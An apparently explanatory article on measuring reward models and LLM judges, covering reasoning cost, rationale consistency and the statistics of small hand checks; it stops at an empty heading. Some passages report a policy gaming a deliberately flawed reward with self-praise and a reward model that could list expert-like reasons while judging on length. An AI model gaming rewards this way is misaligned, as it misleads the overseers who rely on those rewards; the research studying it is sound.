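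Reasoning helps most on mathematics and code, where it increased computation 2.45-fold for the 4B model and 4.28-fold for the 0.6B model. Jayarao and colleagues describe the overhead as less than double, which is true of the 4B model's average. The ratios are estimates from a formula, not measured times, and they look low because reading the prompt accounts for most of the baseline computation. For the 4B model on mathematics and code, computation for generated text alone rose about sevenfold, which is a better guide to the delay.

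Judges that compare two responses at a time also need more calls. To find the best of 32 responses, RRM runs a knockout tournament with 31 comparisons, each with its own chain of reasoning. Comparing every pair would take 496. In one reinforcement learning run, RRM made 32 comparisons to score 8 responses to a prompt, where a classic model would have needed 8 short passes.

A developer could spend the same computation on a larger model instead, and the Qwen 3 results allow a rough comparison. If computation grows in proportion to model size, the 4B model with reasoning off costs about 2.35 times as much as the 1.7B model with reasoning off. The 1.7B model with reasoning on costs between 1.3 and 2.9 times as much, depending on the category:

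| Category | 1.7B, reasoning on | Relative cost | 4B, reasoning off | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.0% | 1.33 | 95.1% | 2.35 |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 1.62 | 60.1% | 2.35 |
| Safety | 71.7% | 1.34 | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| Reasoning | 86.9% | 2.89 | 77.1% | 2.35 |

On mathematics and code, reasoning was ten points more accurate than the larger model and used about a quarter more computation. On hard chat, it matched the larger model with less computation. On safety, the larger model was far more accurate, and the rubric would have used less computation than either. Jayarao and colleagues suggest a mixed system that uses the quick mode for easy cases and reasoning for hard ones. Such a system would need a reliable way to tell easy cases from hard ones.

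None of these studies compares a reasoning reward model with a classic one that has the same starting model, training data and computing budget. Hong et al. and Huang et al. match the starting model and data, but their classic models use far less computation for each verdict. A comparison with a larger classic model, or with an average over several, would be fairer.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

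Training on verdicts alone also rewards lucky guesses. Suppose that 40% of a model's attempts find the real flaw in a response and reach the right verdict 95% of the time, while the other 60% rely on appearances and are right 65% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 77 reach the right verdict and earn the same reward, though 39 of them relied on appearances. On pairs where the better response also looks better, training gives the model no incentive to check anything.

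In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons with those of human experts. They sampled 250 pairs from each of HelpSteer3's four domains, used GPT-5 to break each annotator's explanation into separate, specific points, and kept pairs with three to seven points. Each model then judged the pairs and listed its five most important reasons, which another language model matched to the human points. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague remark couldn't count several times. A model's rationale consistency is the average share of human points that it recovers.

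One prompt asked for adverts for a game called Tips, each under 100 characters. The expert preferred the second of two sets because the first left out the game's name, broke the length limit and used hashtags, but noted that the second omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second set. o3 found three of the expert's four points. o3-mini found none, and praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

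The two models had similar accuracy across the whole test, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy but differed in rationale consistency. Even the best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human points.

The other 60% of the reasoning wasn't necessarily wrong. Two people can prefer the same response for different reasons, and a model gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the annotator missed. Scoring a second expert on the same pairs would show how much of the shortfall is ordinary human variation. The ranking of models seems more dependable than their absolute scores. Scores barely changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of Qwen3 Plus, and the ranking was similar on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

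Wang and colleagues then used the human reasons in training. Their reward is

reward = verdict × reasons,

where the first term is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is higher when the model recovers more of the human points and lists them earlier. At each position where the model's list matches a human point, it takes the share of reasons so far that match, adds up these shares and divides by the number of human points. If the expert made four points and the model matches two of them, in first and third place, the term is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the matches come fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16. A right verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing.

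Training on verdicts alone had lowered rationale consistency, but the combined reward raised it from 25% to 37%. The combined reward also improved accuracy to 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, another test of LLM judges. These scores are 3 and 7 points higher, respectively, than those from training on verdicts alone.

Human explanations may have helped the model trained by Wang and colleagues, but not Nvidia's Pairwise Justifier, because Wang's model wrote its own reasoning and was rewarded for reaching the same points as the annotators instead of imitating their text. Even so, the reward checks only the reasons the model lists, so a model could learn to list the points an expert would make while still basing its verdict on something else, such as length or formatting.

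## How much can a hand check of 20, 50 or 200 examples show?

A hand check of 20 examples can reveal a badly broken reward model, and a check of 200 can estimate an accuracy near 90% to within about four percentage points. But even 200 examples can miss a rare failure, and they are usually too few to show which of two good reward models is better.

These limits assume that the checker picks n verdicts independently and at random from those the reward model gives in use, so each verdict's chance of being right equals the model's true accuracy. A verdict counts as right if the checker agrees with it, so the limits don't account for mistakes in the checker's own labels.

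The score on a small check varies a lot by chance. A model with 90% accuracy gets 45 of 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 2.1, so 43 or 47 would be normal. But a model that picks at random gets 18 or more out of 20 right only about once in 5,000 checks. Twenty examples are therefore enough to catch a serious fault, such as a training set with half its labels reversed.

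### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If people repeated the whole check many times and computed a new range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true accuracy. The textbook version starts from the observed share right, p, and goes 1.96 standard errors either way:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The usual 95% confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal curve. With 45 of 50 right, the interval is 82% to 98%. It becomes unreliable when a small sample scores near 100%. With 18 of 20 right, the upper limit is 103%. With 20 of 20 right, the formula's p(1 − p) term, where p is the share right, is zero, so the interval contains only 100%, even though 20 examples can't prove a model perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use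 the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both faults in real results from a 20-question test of how well language models use tools.

The trouble is that the standard error comes from the observed score, so a lucky run without errors makes the score look certain as well as high. In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson avoided this by asking which true accuracies, a, are compatible with the observed score when the standard error comes from a itself:

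(p − a)² ≤ z² × a(1 − a)/n, with z = 1.96

Solving this quadratic for a gives the two ends of the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 45 right verdicts out of 50, the interval runs from 78.6% to 95.7%. If the true accuracy were 78.6%, the standard error would be 5.8 points, and the observed 90% would be 1.96 standard errors above it. At 95.7%, the standard error would be only 2.9 points, and 90% would be 1.96 standard errors below. The interval therefore extends further below 90% than above it, and it can never go past 100%. Its midpoint is roughly the score after adding two right verdicts and two wrong ones to the sample.

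| Share right | 20 checked | 50 checked | 200 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48% to 85% | 56% to 81% | 63% to 76% |
| 90% | 70% to 97% | 79% to 96% | 85% to 93% |
| 100% | 84% to 100% | 93% to 100% | 98% to 100% |

The 70% row applies to the best reward models, which match the votes of Chatbot Arena users about that often. At that rate, a check of 20 pairs can't rule out that the model is guessing. Published checks have the same limits. For instance, three doctoral students agreed with RewardBench's labels on 49 of 50 items, which shows only that the labels on such items are right somewhere between 90% and nearly 100% of the time.

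Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many examples. At 90% accuracy, getting within three points either way takes about 400 examples, and getting within one point takes about 3,500. Fewer are needed when the check covers much of a small, fixed set. If someone checks 200 of 400 verdicts and wants to know only how many of those 400 are right, the standard error is about 30% smaller than it would be for a large set, because half the verdicts have already been checked.

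### How the methods perform below 100 items

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true accuracies to measure each kind of interval's coverage, which is how often it contains the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100% and generated 200 sets of results from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often with smaller samples.

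Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly. A bootstrap draws a resample of n items at random from the n checked, putting each one back before the next draw, and computes the score. It repeats this thousands of times and keeps the middle 95% of the scores. If the check found no errors, no resample can contain one, so the interval again shrinks to a single point.

Wilson intervals had close to 95% coverage even on small samples. So did simple Bayesian intervals, which start by treating every accuracy as equally likely and then update on the results. The two hardly differ in practice, and for 45 correct out of 50, both run from 79% to 96%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either over the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees its coverage by being wider than necessary.

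Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a larger set of simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free statistics program for AI tests. For right-or-wrong results, the true rates ranged from 2% to 98%. These are the average coverages of 95% intervals:

| Items | Wilson | Textbook normal | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95.6% | 69.1% | 69.4% |
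| 30 | 95.9% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| 50 | 95.2% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| 80 | 96.0% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 94.6% | 91.3% | 91.4% |

Rates near 0% or 100% explain much of the shortfall. A model with 98% accuracy makes no errors on 15 items 74% of the time. The textbook and bootstrap intervals then shrink to the single value 100% and exclude the true 98%, so their coverage can't exceed 26%. The Wilson interval's coverage never fell below 90.8% at any rate or sample size that Arawjo tried.

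The gap was smaller when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results. Bootstrap coverage was 85.5% at 15 items and 95.3% at 100, while Wilson coverage stayed near 96%. The bootstrap also did fairly well on simulated ratings from 1 to 5, with 92.1% coverage at 15 items. The bootstrap is least reliable when nearly every verdict is right, as a developer hopes they will be when checking a good reward model on clear pairs. Arawjo advises against ordinary bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and evalstats reports no statistics below 15.

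### When a check finds no errors

A check with no errors calls for a different question, which is how high the error rate could be without showing up. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n correct verdicts in a row is (1 − e)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives the highest error rate that the check leaves plausible:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After a perfect score, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 13.9% for 20 items and 5.8% for 50. For n items the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is one-sided because a perfect score leaves open only how high the error rate could be. The Wilson interval in the earlier table splits its 5% between two sides, so its upper limit is slightly higher, at 16% for 20 out of 20.

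A single error loosens the bound considerably. With one error in 50, the highest plausible error rate rises from 5.8% to 9.1%.

The same expression gives the chance of missing a failure altogether. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to invented web links, and this affects 1% of responses. The chance that 100 random checks include no such case is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Items checked | Error rate still plausible after no errors | Chance of missing a 1% failure | Chance of missing a 5% failure |
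|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 13% | less than 0.01% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | less than 0.01% |

It takes about 300 random checks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a failure that occurs in 1% of cases, and one example may not be enough for the checker to recognise a pattern. Yet a 1% failure rate would have produced 10,000 wrong rewards in OpenAI's early work on summarisation, which used a million summaries during training.

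### Comparing two reward models

Hand checks often serve to choose between two reward models. Suppose that model A gets 70 of 100 pairs right and model B gets 76 right on the same pairs:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 62 | 8 |
| A wrong | 14 | 16 |

The 78 pairs on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to separate the models. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 22. If the models were equally accurate, each of those pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 14 in 22 tosses, in either direction:

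p = 2 × P(8 or fewer heads in 22 tosses) = 0.29

Two equally accurate models would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time, so the check gives little reason to prefer B.

A variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, gives 0.21 here. Arawjo recommends it for right-or-wrong results. In the simulations, the ordinary test wrongly found a difference between equal models 1.0% of the time and mid-p did so 1.9% of the time, both well under the permitted 5%. When the models did differ, the ordinary test detected it 28% of the time and mid-p 33%. With 22 differing pairs, mid-p falls below 0.05 only if the split is 6 to 16 or more uneven, which on 100 pairs means a gap of at least 10 points.

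An interval for the gap is more informative than a p-value. The Bonett-Price interval, which evalstats uses, adds one to each of the two counts of differing pairs and two to the total, then applies the normal formula to the difference. Here it runs from B being 3.5 points worse to 15.2 points better. In Arawjo's simulations, it contained the true difference on average 99.2% of the time at 15 items and 96.7% at 100. Bootstrap intervals for the same differences did so only 63% of the time at 15 items and 89% at 100, though on samples of real benchmark results they did about as well as Bonett-Price by 100 items.

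Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons because they found that textbook and bootstrap intervals did badly on small samples. Arawjo tested that method against the Bonett-Price interval. In the worst scenario, the Bayesian interval contained the true value 89.0% of the time and the Bonett-Price interval 91.7%, but the Bayesian method detected real differences slightly more often (24% of the time against 20%). Either method is a reasonable choice for a hand check.

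### How many pairs a comparison needs

We can work out in advance how large a comparison must be. Each pair gets a value of +1 if only model B is right, −1 if only model A is right, and 0 otherwise. The average value is the accuracy gap, d. If the models differ on a share s of pairs, each value has a variance of s − d², which is close to s when the gap is small. The standard error of the average over n pairs is then about √(s/n).

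The observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the usual 5% level. It varies around the true gap, and 80% of a normal curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

d = 2.8 × √(s/n), so n = 7.84 × s/d²

When the models differ on 20% of pairs, a check needs about 630 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. With the same share of differing pairs, a 10-point gap needs about 160 pairs and a 2-point gap about 3,900. A check of 100 pairs would detect the 5-point gap only about a fifth of the time, and a check of 200 about a third.

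Using the same pairs for both models already greatly reduces the number needed. If each model had its own random sample, and their true accuracies were 70% and 75%, the comparison would need about 1,250 pairs per model.

McNemar's test compares two reward models using only the pairs on which they pick different winners. When they pick the same winner, they are both right or both wrong, so the human label doesn't affect the comparison. A developer can therefore run both models on 630 unlabelled pairs and have a person judge only the roughly 126 on which their picks differ. The result shows which model is more accurate and by how much, but not how accurate either one is.

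Comparing more models raises the chance of a false positive. Comparing five models in pairs takes ten tests, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 40%. The Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for intervals, brings the overall chance back to 5% by lowering the significance threshold for each test to 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5%. Because the tests share the same items, the true risk is lower than 40% and the correction is somewhat cautious.

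If you use a hand check to pick the best of several reward models, the winner's score is likely to be higher than its true accuracy, as it is after any tuning on a test set. If eight reward models are each 75% accurate and make independent errors, the best score on a check of 50 pairs will be about 84% on average. The effect is smaller when the models tend to get the same pairs wrong.

### Subgroups

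A check that is large enough overall can be far too small for each kind of prompt. An example comes from *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), in which an LLM judge classified how language models had handled requests. One person classified a sample of the same responses. These are the judge's matches with that person, with Wilson intervals added:

| Person's label | Judge agreed | Share | 95% interval |
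|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 35 of 38 | 92% | 79% to 97% |
| Refusal | 18 of 21 | 86% | 65% to 95% |
| Clarification | 14 of 15 | 93% | 70% to 99% |
| Safe help | 5 of 27 | 19% | 8% to 37% |
| Source isolation | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 49% |
| All | 72 of 105 | 69% | 59% to 77% |

The judge's score was not close to the overall 69% in any group. It did well on three groups and badly on safe help, and 27 examples were enough to show this because the failure was so large. They would not have been enough to distinguish 85% from 95%. The judge missed all four source isolation examples, so its true accuracy there could be anywhere from zero to almost half, but four misses in a row are a good reason to check more.

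Measuring a difference between two subgroups takes even more data than measuring accuracy within one. Suppose a reward model gets 18 of 20 coding pairs right but only 14 of 20 safety pairs, a gap of 20 percentage points. Fisher's exact test, the standard test for two separate groups, gives a p-value of 0.24 for this gap.

A category with few examples can also look weak by chance. Suppose that a reward model is right 90% of the time on every category of prompt, and a checker divides 100 examples equally among ten categories. The chance that the model gets seven or fewer right in a particular category is 7%, and the chance that this happens in at least one of the ten is 52%. A checker who finds a category that looks weak can draw new examples from it to see whether the weakness persists.

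Someone who decides before sampling that a rare category matters can check more examples from it. To estimate overall accuracy, they must then weight each category's accuracy by its share of real use, because a plain average would count the rare category too heavily.

### Several items from one prompt

Ten pairs made from one prompt tell a checker less than ten pairs from ten prompts. If the reward model misunderstands the prompt, it may get all ten wrong together. This breaks the assumption of independent draws, and the usual correction is the design effect:

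design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items from each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same prompt. ρ is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different prompts, and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would provide the same precision.

Suppose a hand check of 50 pairs uses ten prompts with five pairs each, and the correlation between results on the same prompt (ρ) is 0.3. The design effect is then 2.2, so the 50 pairs give about as much information as 23 independent pairs. If the reward model gets 45 of the 50 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 71–97%, compared with 79–96% if all 50 pairs were independent.

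The loss of precision can be much larger. Qiu measured it in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in fixed templates. A small mathematics model answered every problem, and Qiu then repeatedly drew test sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each.

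The correlation was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems provided only as much information as 13 independent ones. The textbook interval's coverage fell from 99% to 51%, but its width stayed about the same because its formula depends only on the score and the number of problems.

Sources don't always matter this much. Qiu repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs in 12 code repositories, using results from 129 AI systems. The median correlation within a repository was only 0.03. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, making the estimate about as precise as one from 26 random tasks. Pairs that share a prompt are probably more like versions of one template than like bugs in one repository, but neither experiment tested a reward model.

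Correcting the interval afterwards is difficult when there are few prompts. A bootstrap that resamples whole sources instead of single items reached only 85% coverage with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. With one repository there was nothing to resample, and coverage was zero. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other data in advance and widening the interval by the square root of the design effect, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests. In simulations of grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that includes the groups in its structure had the right coverage at every sample size.

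For a hand check, it is easier to avoid the problem by taking one pair from each prompt. Reading a new prompt takes longer than reading another pair of responses to a familiar one. But if results from the same prompt are as correlated as in GSM-Symbolic, four more pairs from that prompt together add only about a quarter as much information as one pair from a new prompt.

### The uncertainty of kappa

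Researchers often summarise a hand check with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For preference pairs shown in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is about twice the accuracy minus one. With 45 of 50 right, kappa is 0.80, and the accuracy interval of 79% to 96% becomes 0.57 to 0.91. The kappa interval is twice as wide, and people tend to read small differences in kappa as meaningful.

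Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, report a hand check with its uncertainty in full. Their benchmark tests whether language models offer useful help that the user hasn't asked for, and GPT-5.4 grades each response as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. On 45 responses with at least three human ratings, GPT-5.4 matched the majority 29 times, or 64%. People had given 25 passes, 10 partial passes and 10 fails, while GPT-5.4 had given 18, 15 and 12. The agreement expected by chance is therefore

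(25 × 18 + 10 × 15 + 10 × 12) / 45² = 0.36

and kappa is (0.64 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.45. Its 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.65. On a popular verbal scale for kappa, that range stretches from "fair" to "substantial" agreement.

Harfi and colleagues also computed a weighted kappa, which treats a pass graded as partial as a smaller error than a pass graded as a fail. It was 0.59 overall. For the benchmark's three kinds of situation, it was 0.40, 0.51 and 0.79, based on 14, 13 and 18 responses respectively. The interval for the lowest runs from 0.02, which is almost no agreement beyond chance, to 0.84, which is above the highest of the three estimates. They therefore treat the order of the three as a rough indication. Their bootstrap intervals may also be too narrow for samples this small.

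Kappa also depends on how common each label is. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad responses has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the responses are bad, but 0.43 if 5% are bad. A kappa from a deliberately balanced sample, like the one for ProactBench, therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use.

When one label is very rare, kappa can depend on a handful of items. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a check in which an LLM judge and the researchers labelled 105 responses for whether they contained a faithful description. They agreed on 102, or 97%. But the judge had called every response faithful, including the three that the researchers considered inaccurate. A judge that gave the same answer without reading anything would have done equally well, so kappa is exactly 0. Catching one of the three would have raised kappa to 0.49, and catching two would have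 raised it to 0.80, while the agreement rate would have risen by only one percentage point each time.

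## What can go wrong in a hand check besides small numbers?

A larger sample reduces only random error. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of short responses and 75% of long ones, and half of the responses in use are long. Its overall accuracy is 85%. If the checker skips the long responses because they take too long to read, the measured accuracy will be about 95%. After 1,000 labels, the 95% confidence interval will run from 93.5% to 96.2%, well above the true accuracy.

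A hand check can also go wrong because of which items researchers choose, what the labellers know, how researchers summarise the result and when they do the check.

### Choosing the items

An unrepresentative sample can sometimes be useful. Suppose researchers want to know whether wrong benchmark labels explain the errors of good reward models. They have people relabel 50 items that those models often get wrong. Wrong labels should be more common among such items, because a model that picks the better response is marked as making an error whenever the label is wrong. If people still agree with the benchmark on nearly all 50, wrong labels probably explain few of these errors.

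The same sample couldn't show how often the benchmark's labels are wrong overall. If a label is wrong and the reward models make the same mistake, their answers are marked correct, so the item never enters the sample. The sample also couldn't show how accurate the reward models are, because the researchers picked only items where the models' answers were marked wrong.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, ranked 18 language models partly by reward-model scores. They checked two reward models against existing votes by Chatbot Arena users, who had no reward-model scores to influence them. One was an in-house model from the company behind the site, and the other was the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. These are the accuracies, with Wilson intervals added:

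| Subject | Pairs | In-house model | 95% interval | Skywork | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 67% to 80% | 57.3% | 50% to 64% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 80% to 92% | 70.8% | 62% to 78% |
| Other expert subjects | 200 | 71.5% | 65% to 77% | 65.5% | 59% to 72% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 70% to 78% | 59.6% | 55% to 64% |

The in-house model is clearly better in three of the four subjects, where it leads by 15 to 17 points, but it leads by only six in the fourth, "other expert subjects". If the two models picked different winners on 30% of the pairs in that group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 7.6 points either way. The check therefore doesn't fully support Li and colleagues' statement that their model is substantially closer to human preferences in every subject.

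Li and colleagues left out ties, so the accuracies in the table don't cover close calls. The votes were also about responses that users had seen on the site, while the reward models later scored new responses from 18 recent models. More votes of the same kind would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show how accurate either reward model is on the new responses.

### Checking only the flagged cases

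A sample can be most misleading when it depends on the model's own verdict. Bad responses are often rare, so it is tempting to read only the ones that the model has flagged. Suppose that a reward model gives 40 of 1,000 responses a score low enough to flag them:

| | Actually bad | Actually fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 38 | 922 | 960 |
| Total | 76 | 924 | 1,000 |

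Someone who reads only flagged responses can count a reward model's false alarms but not its misses, however many responses they read. Suppose the model flags 40 responses as bad, and 38 of them are. A person who reads all 40 will report that the model is right 95% of the time, even though it missed another 38, half of all the bad responses.

In reinforcement learning, misses are usually more dangerous than false alarms, which withhold reward from good responses. A miss rewards a bad response, and training makes rewarded responses more common.

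Counting the bad responses that the model fails to flag also takes many checks. A random check of 50 of the 960 unflagged responses would find two bad ones on average, and about 13% of such checks would find none. If the checker finds two, the 95% interval for the share of unflagged responses that are bad is 1.1% to 13.5%, or about 11 to 129 misses. The model might then be catching anywhere from 23% to 78% of all the bad responses.

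### What the labellers know

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a flawed reward to see how a policy would exploit it. One LLM judge scored each response against a written rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The policy trained on the sum of the score and the bonus.

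Wang and colleagues used the rubric judge's score as their measure of real quality, so they checked that score by hand. Two of the authors split 24 randomly chosen training steps and scored the responses with the same rubric and guidelines as the judge. The mean absolute error was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the two could see the judge's scores while scoring.

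The result suggests that the judge applied the rubric much as its designers would. It can't show that outsiders would agree or that the rubric captures quality, because the authors used the same rubric. If only one author scored each step, it also doesn't show how much the two authors would differ.

The average error alone isn't enough to compute a confidence interval, because it doesn't show how the errors were spread. A mean error of 0.095 could come from 24 errors of about 0.1 each, or from 20 perfect scores and four that were off by 0.57. If those four came from late in training, the judge would be unreliable just when the policy was exploiting the flaw.

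The same paper has a better-designed check of a different question, whether people can reliably recognise the unwanted feature. Five authors independently labelled the feature as absent, weak or dominant in 120 responses from before, around and after the point when the policy began to exploit the flaw. They saw the responses in random order, without the training step or the score, and had practised on separate examples that didn't count towards the results.

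Hiding the training step matters because a labeller who knows that a response comes from late in training will expect to find the feature. Any two of the five labellers gave the same label 85% of the time on average, and only one response received both the lowest and the highest label. But all five were authors who had studied the same definitions, so their agreement shows that they could apply those definitions consistently. Outsiders might interpret the definitions differently.

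With chain-of-thought reward models, the checker may also be swayed by reading the model's reasoning before judging the response. Suppose a checker working alone is right 84% of the time and the reward model 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on about 70% of pairs. If the checker reads the reasoning first and adopts the model's verdict on half of the pairs where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to about 85%, although the model is no more accurate. Labelling more pairs in the same way would make the estimate of agreement more precise but would not remove this bias.

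Reading the reasoning afterwards may also reveal a real flaw that the checker overlooked. The checker can write down a verdict before reading it, then record any change of mind. The accuracy estimate uses the original verdicts, and a second person can review the changes to see whether the reasoning helped or misled the checker. The same precaution applies to checks of benchmark labels, because agreeing with a given answer is easier than reaching it unaided.

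### What an agreement figure can hide

*CogEvol* (2026) describes models that generate interactive teaching pages. Their reward combines ratings from LLM judges with results from a program that tests each page's controls. To check the reward, a rater (apparently just one) scored 128 pages from 0 to 5 without seeing the reward scores. The rank correlation between the rater's scores and the reward was 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If the pages were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.66 to 0.82. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54, while the rater's scores averaged only 0.25.

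Rank correlation ignores this gap because it uses only the order of the scores. The gap may do little harm in training, where the algorithm compares only pages made for the same prompt. It matters more when people read the score as a grade. The CogEvol team also uses the reward to score its benchmark, where its larger model gets 63.7 out of 100. A rater this strict would probably give those pages much lower marks.

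The correlation may also make the reward look more useful for training than it is. The 128 pages came from a small, weak model and a larger, stronger one, which each made eight pages for each of eight prompts. Suppose the rater and the reward both ranked every page from the stronger model above every page from the weaker one, but their rankings of each model's own pages were unrelated. The rank correlation over all 128 pages would still be 0.75.

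Such a reward would be useless for training, which depends on ranking pages that one model made for one prompt. The real data are unlikely to be this extreme, but a correlation within each group of eight pages would be a better test. With only eight prompts, the interval is also probably too narrow.

A reward can disagree with a human rater without being wrong. The reward gave zero to 18 pages that didn't work, but the rater gave 13 of them some credit, probably for their appearance and content. The CogEvol team kept the zeros on purpose, because partial credit would encourage the policy to make pages that look finished but don't respond to the user.

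The human baseline can be misleading too. In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tell a robot arm which block to move next. An LLM judge gave each instruction a reward of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, depending on how closely it matched an expert's. To check the judge, three people labelled 100 responses, and their majority label counted as correct. The judge matched that label on 90 responses, and two alternative judges matched it on 91 and 93. The intervals run from 83% to 94% for the judge with 90 matches and from 86% to 97% for the one with 93. Wu and colleagues don't mention whether the annotators could see the judges' scores.

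Comparing judges and annotators by how often they match the majority label favors the annotators, because each annotator's own vote helped decide that label. Individual annotators matched it on 94.7 of the 100 items on average, which makes the judges seem slightly less reliable than people. If every item had a majority label, that average implies that on 16 items one annotator disagreed with the other two, and that two annotators agreed with each other on only about 89 items on average. The judges do as well as a person by that standard, although being compared with a pooled label gave them an advantage.

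Wu and colleagues also conclude that the choice of judge makes little difference. The check supports this only for overall agreement with the majority. Two judges that match the majority on 90 and 93 of 100 items could still disagree with each other on up to 17, and a policy might learn different things from each judge.

### Using the same items twice

Developers often improve a judge's prompt by reading the judge's mistakes. If a developer finds five errors in 50 verdicts, rewrites the prompt to fix them and then gets a perfect score on the same 50 items, that score mainly shows that the new prompt handles five known cases. Labelling more items helps only if those items played no part in the rewriting, so it is best to set some items aside at the start.

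The CogEvol team chose prompts for its judges by how well the resulting scores agreed with human ratings. On the 128 pages, the new prompts raised the rank correlation from 0.71 to 0.75. *CogEvol* doesn't say whether the team also used those pages to choose the prompts. If it did, 0.75 is probably a little too high.

With the old prompts, the judge gave 91% of 500 pages from one model the top mark for scientific correctness, which left almost no way to tell them apart. This fault was visible without any human labels. The new prompts reduced that share to 3%.

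### Checking before training changes the responses

Wu and colleagues' 100 responses came from the model before training. All ten of the main judge's mistakes were about whether a differently worded instruction would have the same effect as the expert's, which would earn it 0.25 instead of 0. Such borderline cases may become more common as the model learns to avoid obvious mistakes. Suppose that 20 of the 100 responses were borderline and the judge was wrong on half of them. If 50 in every 100 are borderline after training and the judge still gets half of them wrong, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 75%.

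Training can also make a rare flaw common. In the six runs where Wang and colleagues' policy exploited the flawed reward, the exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, so a check of the first 60 steps would have been too early in all six.

Suppose self-praise appears in one response in 200 before training. A check of 100 responses will miss it 61% of the time. If training raises the rate to 40%, a check of ten responses will catch it more than 99% of the time. Someone who can label only 100 responses will therefore usually learn more by spreading them over the training run than by labeling them all at the start.

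Comparing only the first and last checkpoints (saved versions of the model) can show that something has gone wrong, but not when. In one of Wang and colleagues' development runs, an AI agent searching for the start of the exploitation relied mostly on this comparison and put the start at step 631, when the reference value was 116. They advise human auditors to sample checkpoints across the whole run, then look more closely where the unwanted feature becomes more common.

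Even a late hand check can fail if it covers only what the reward already measures. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on preference pairs chosen for correct text in the picture. With one training method, the text score rose from 0.59 to 0.70, while a score for whether the picture matched the request fell from 0.63 to 0.46. A person checking only the text would have seen an improvement. After training, Han and colleagues had people compare images for 30 prompts and asked them about visual quality as well.

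### What informal checks can find

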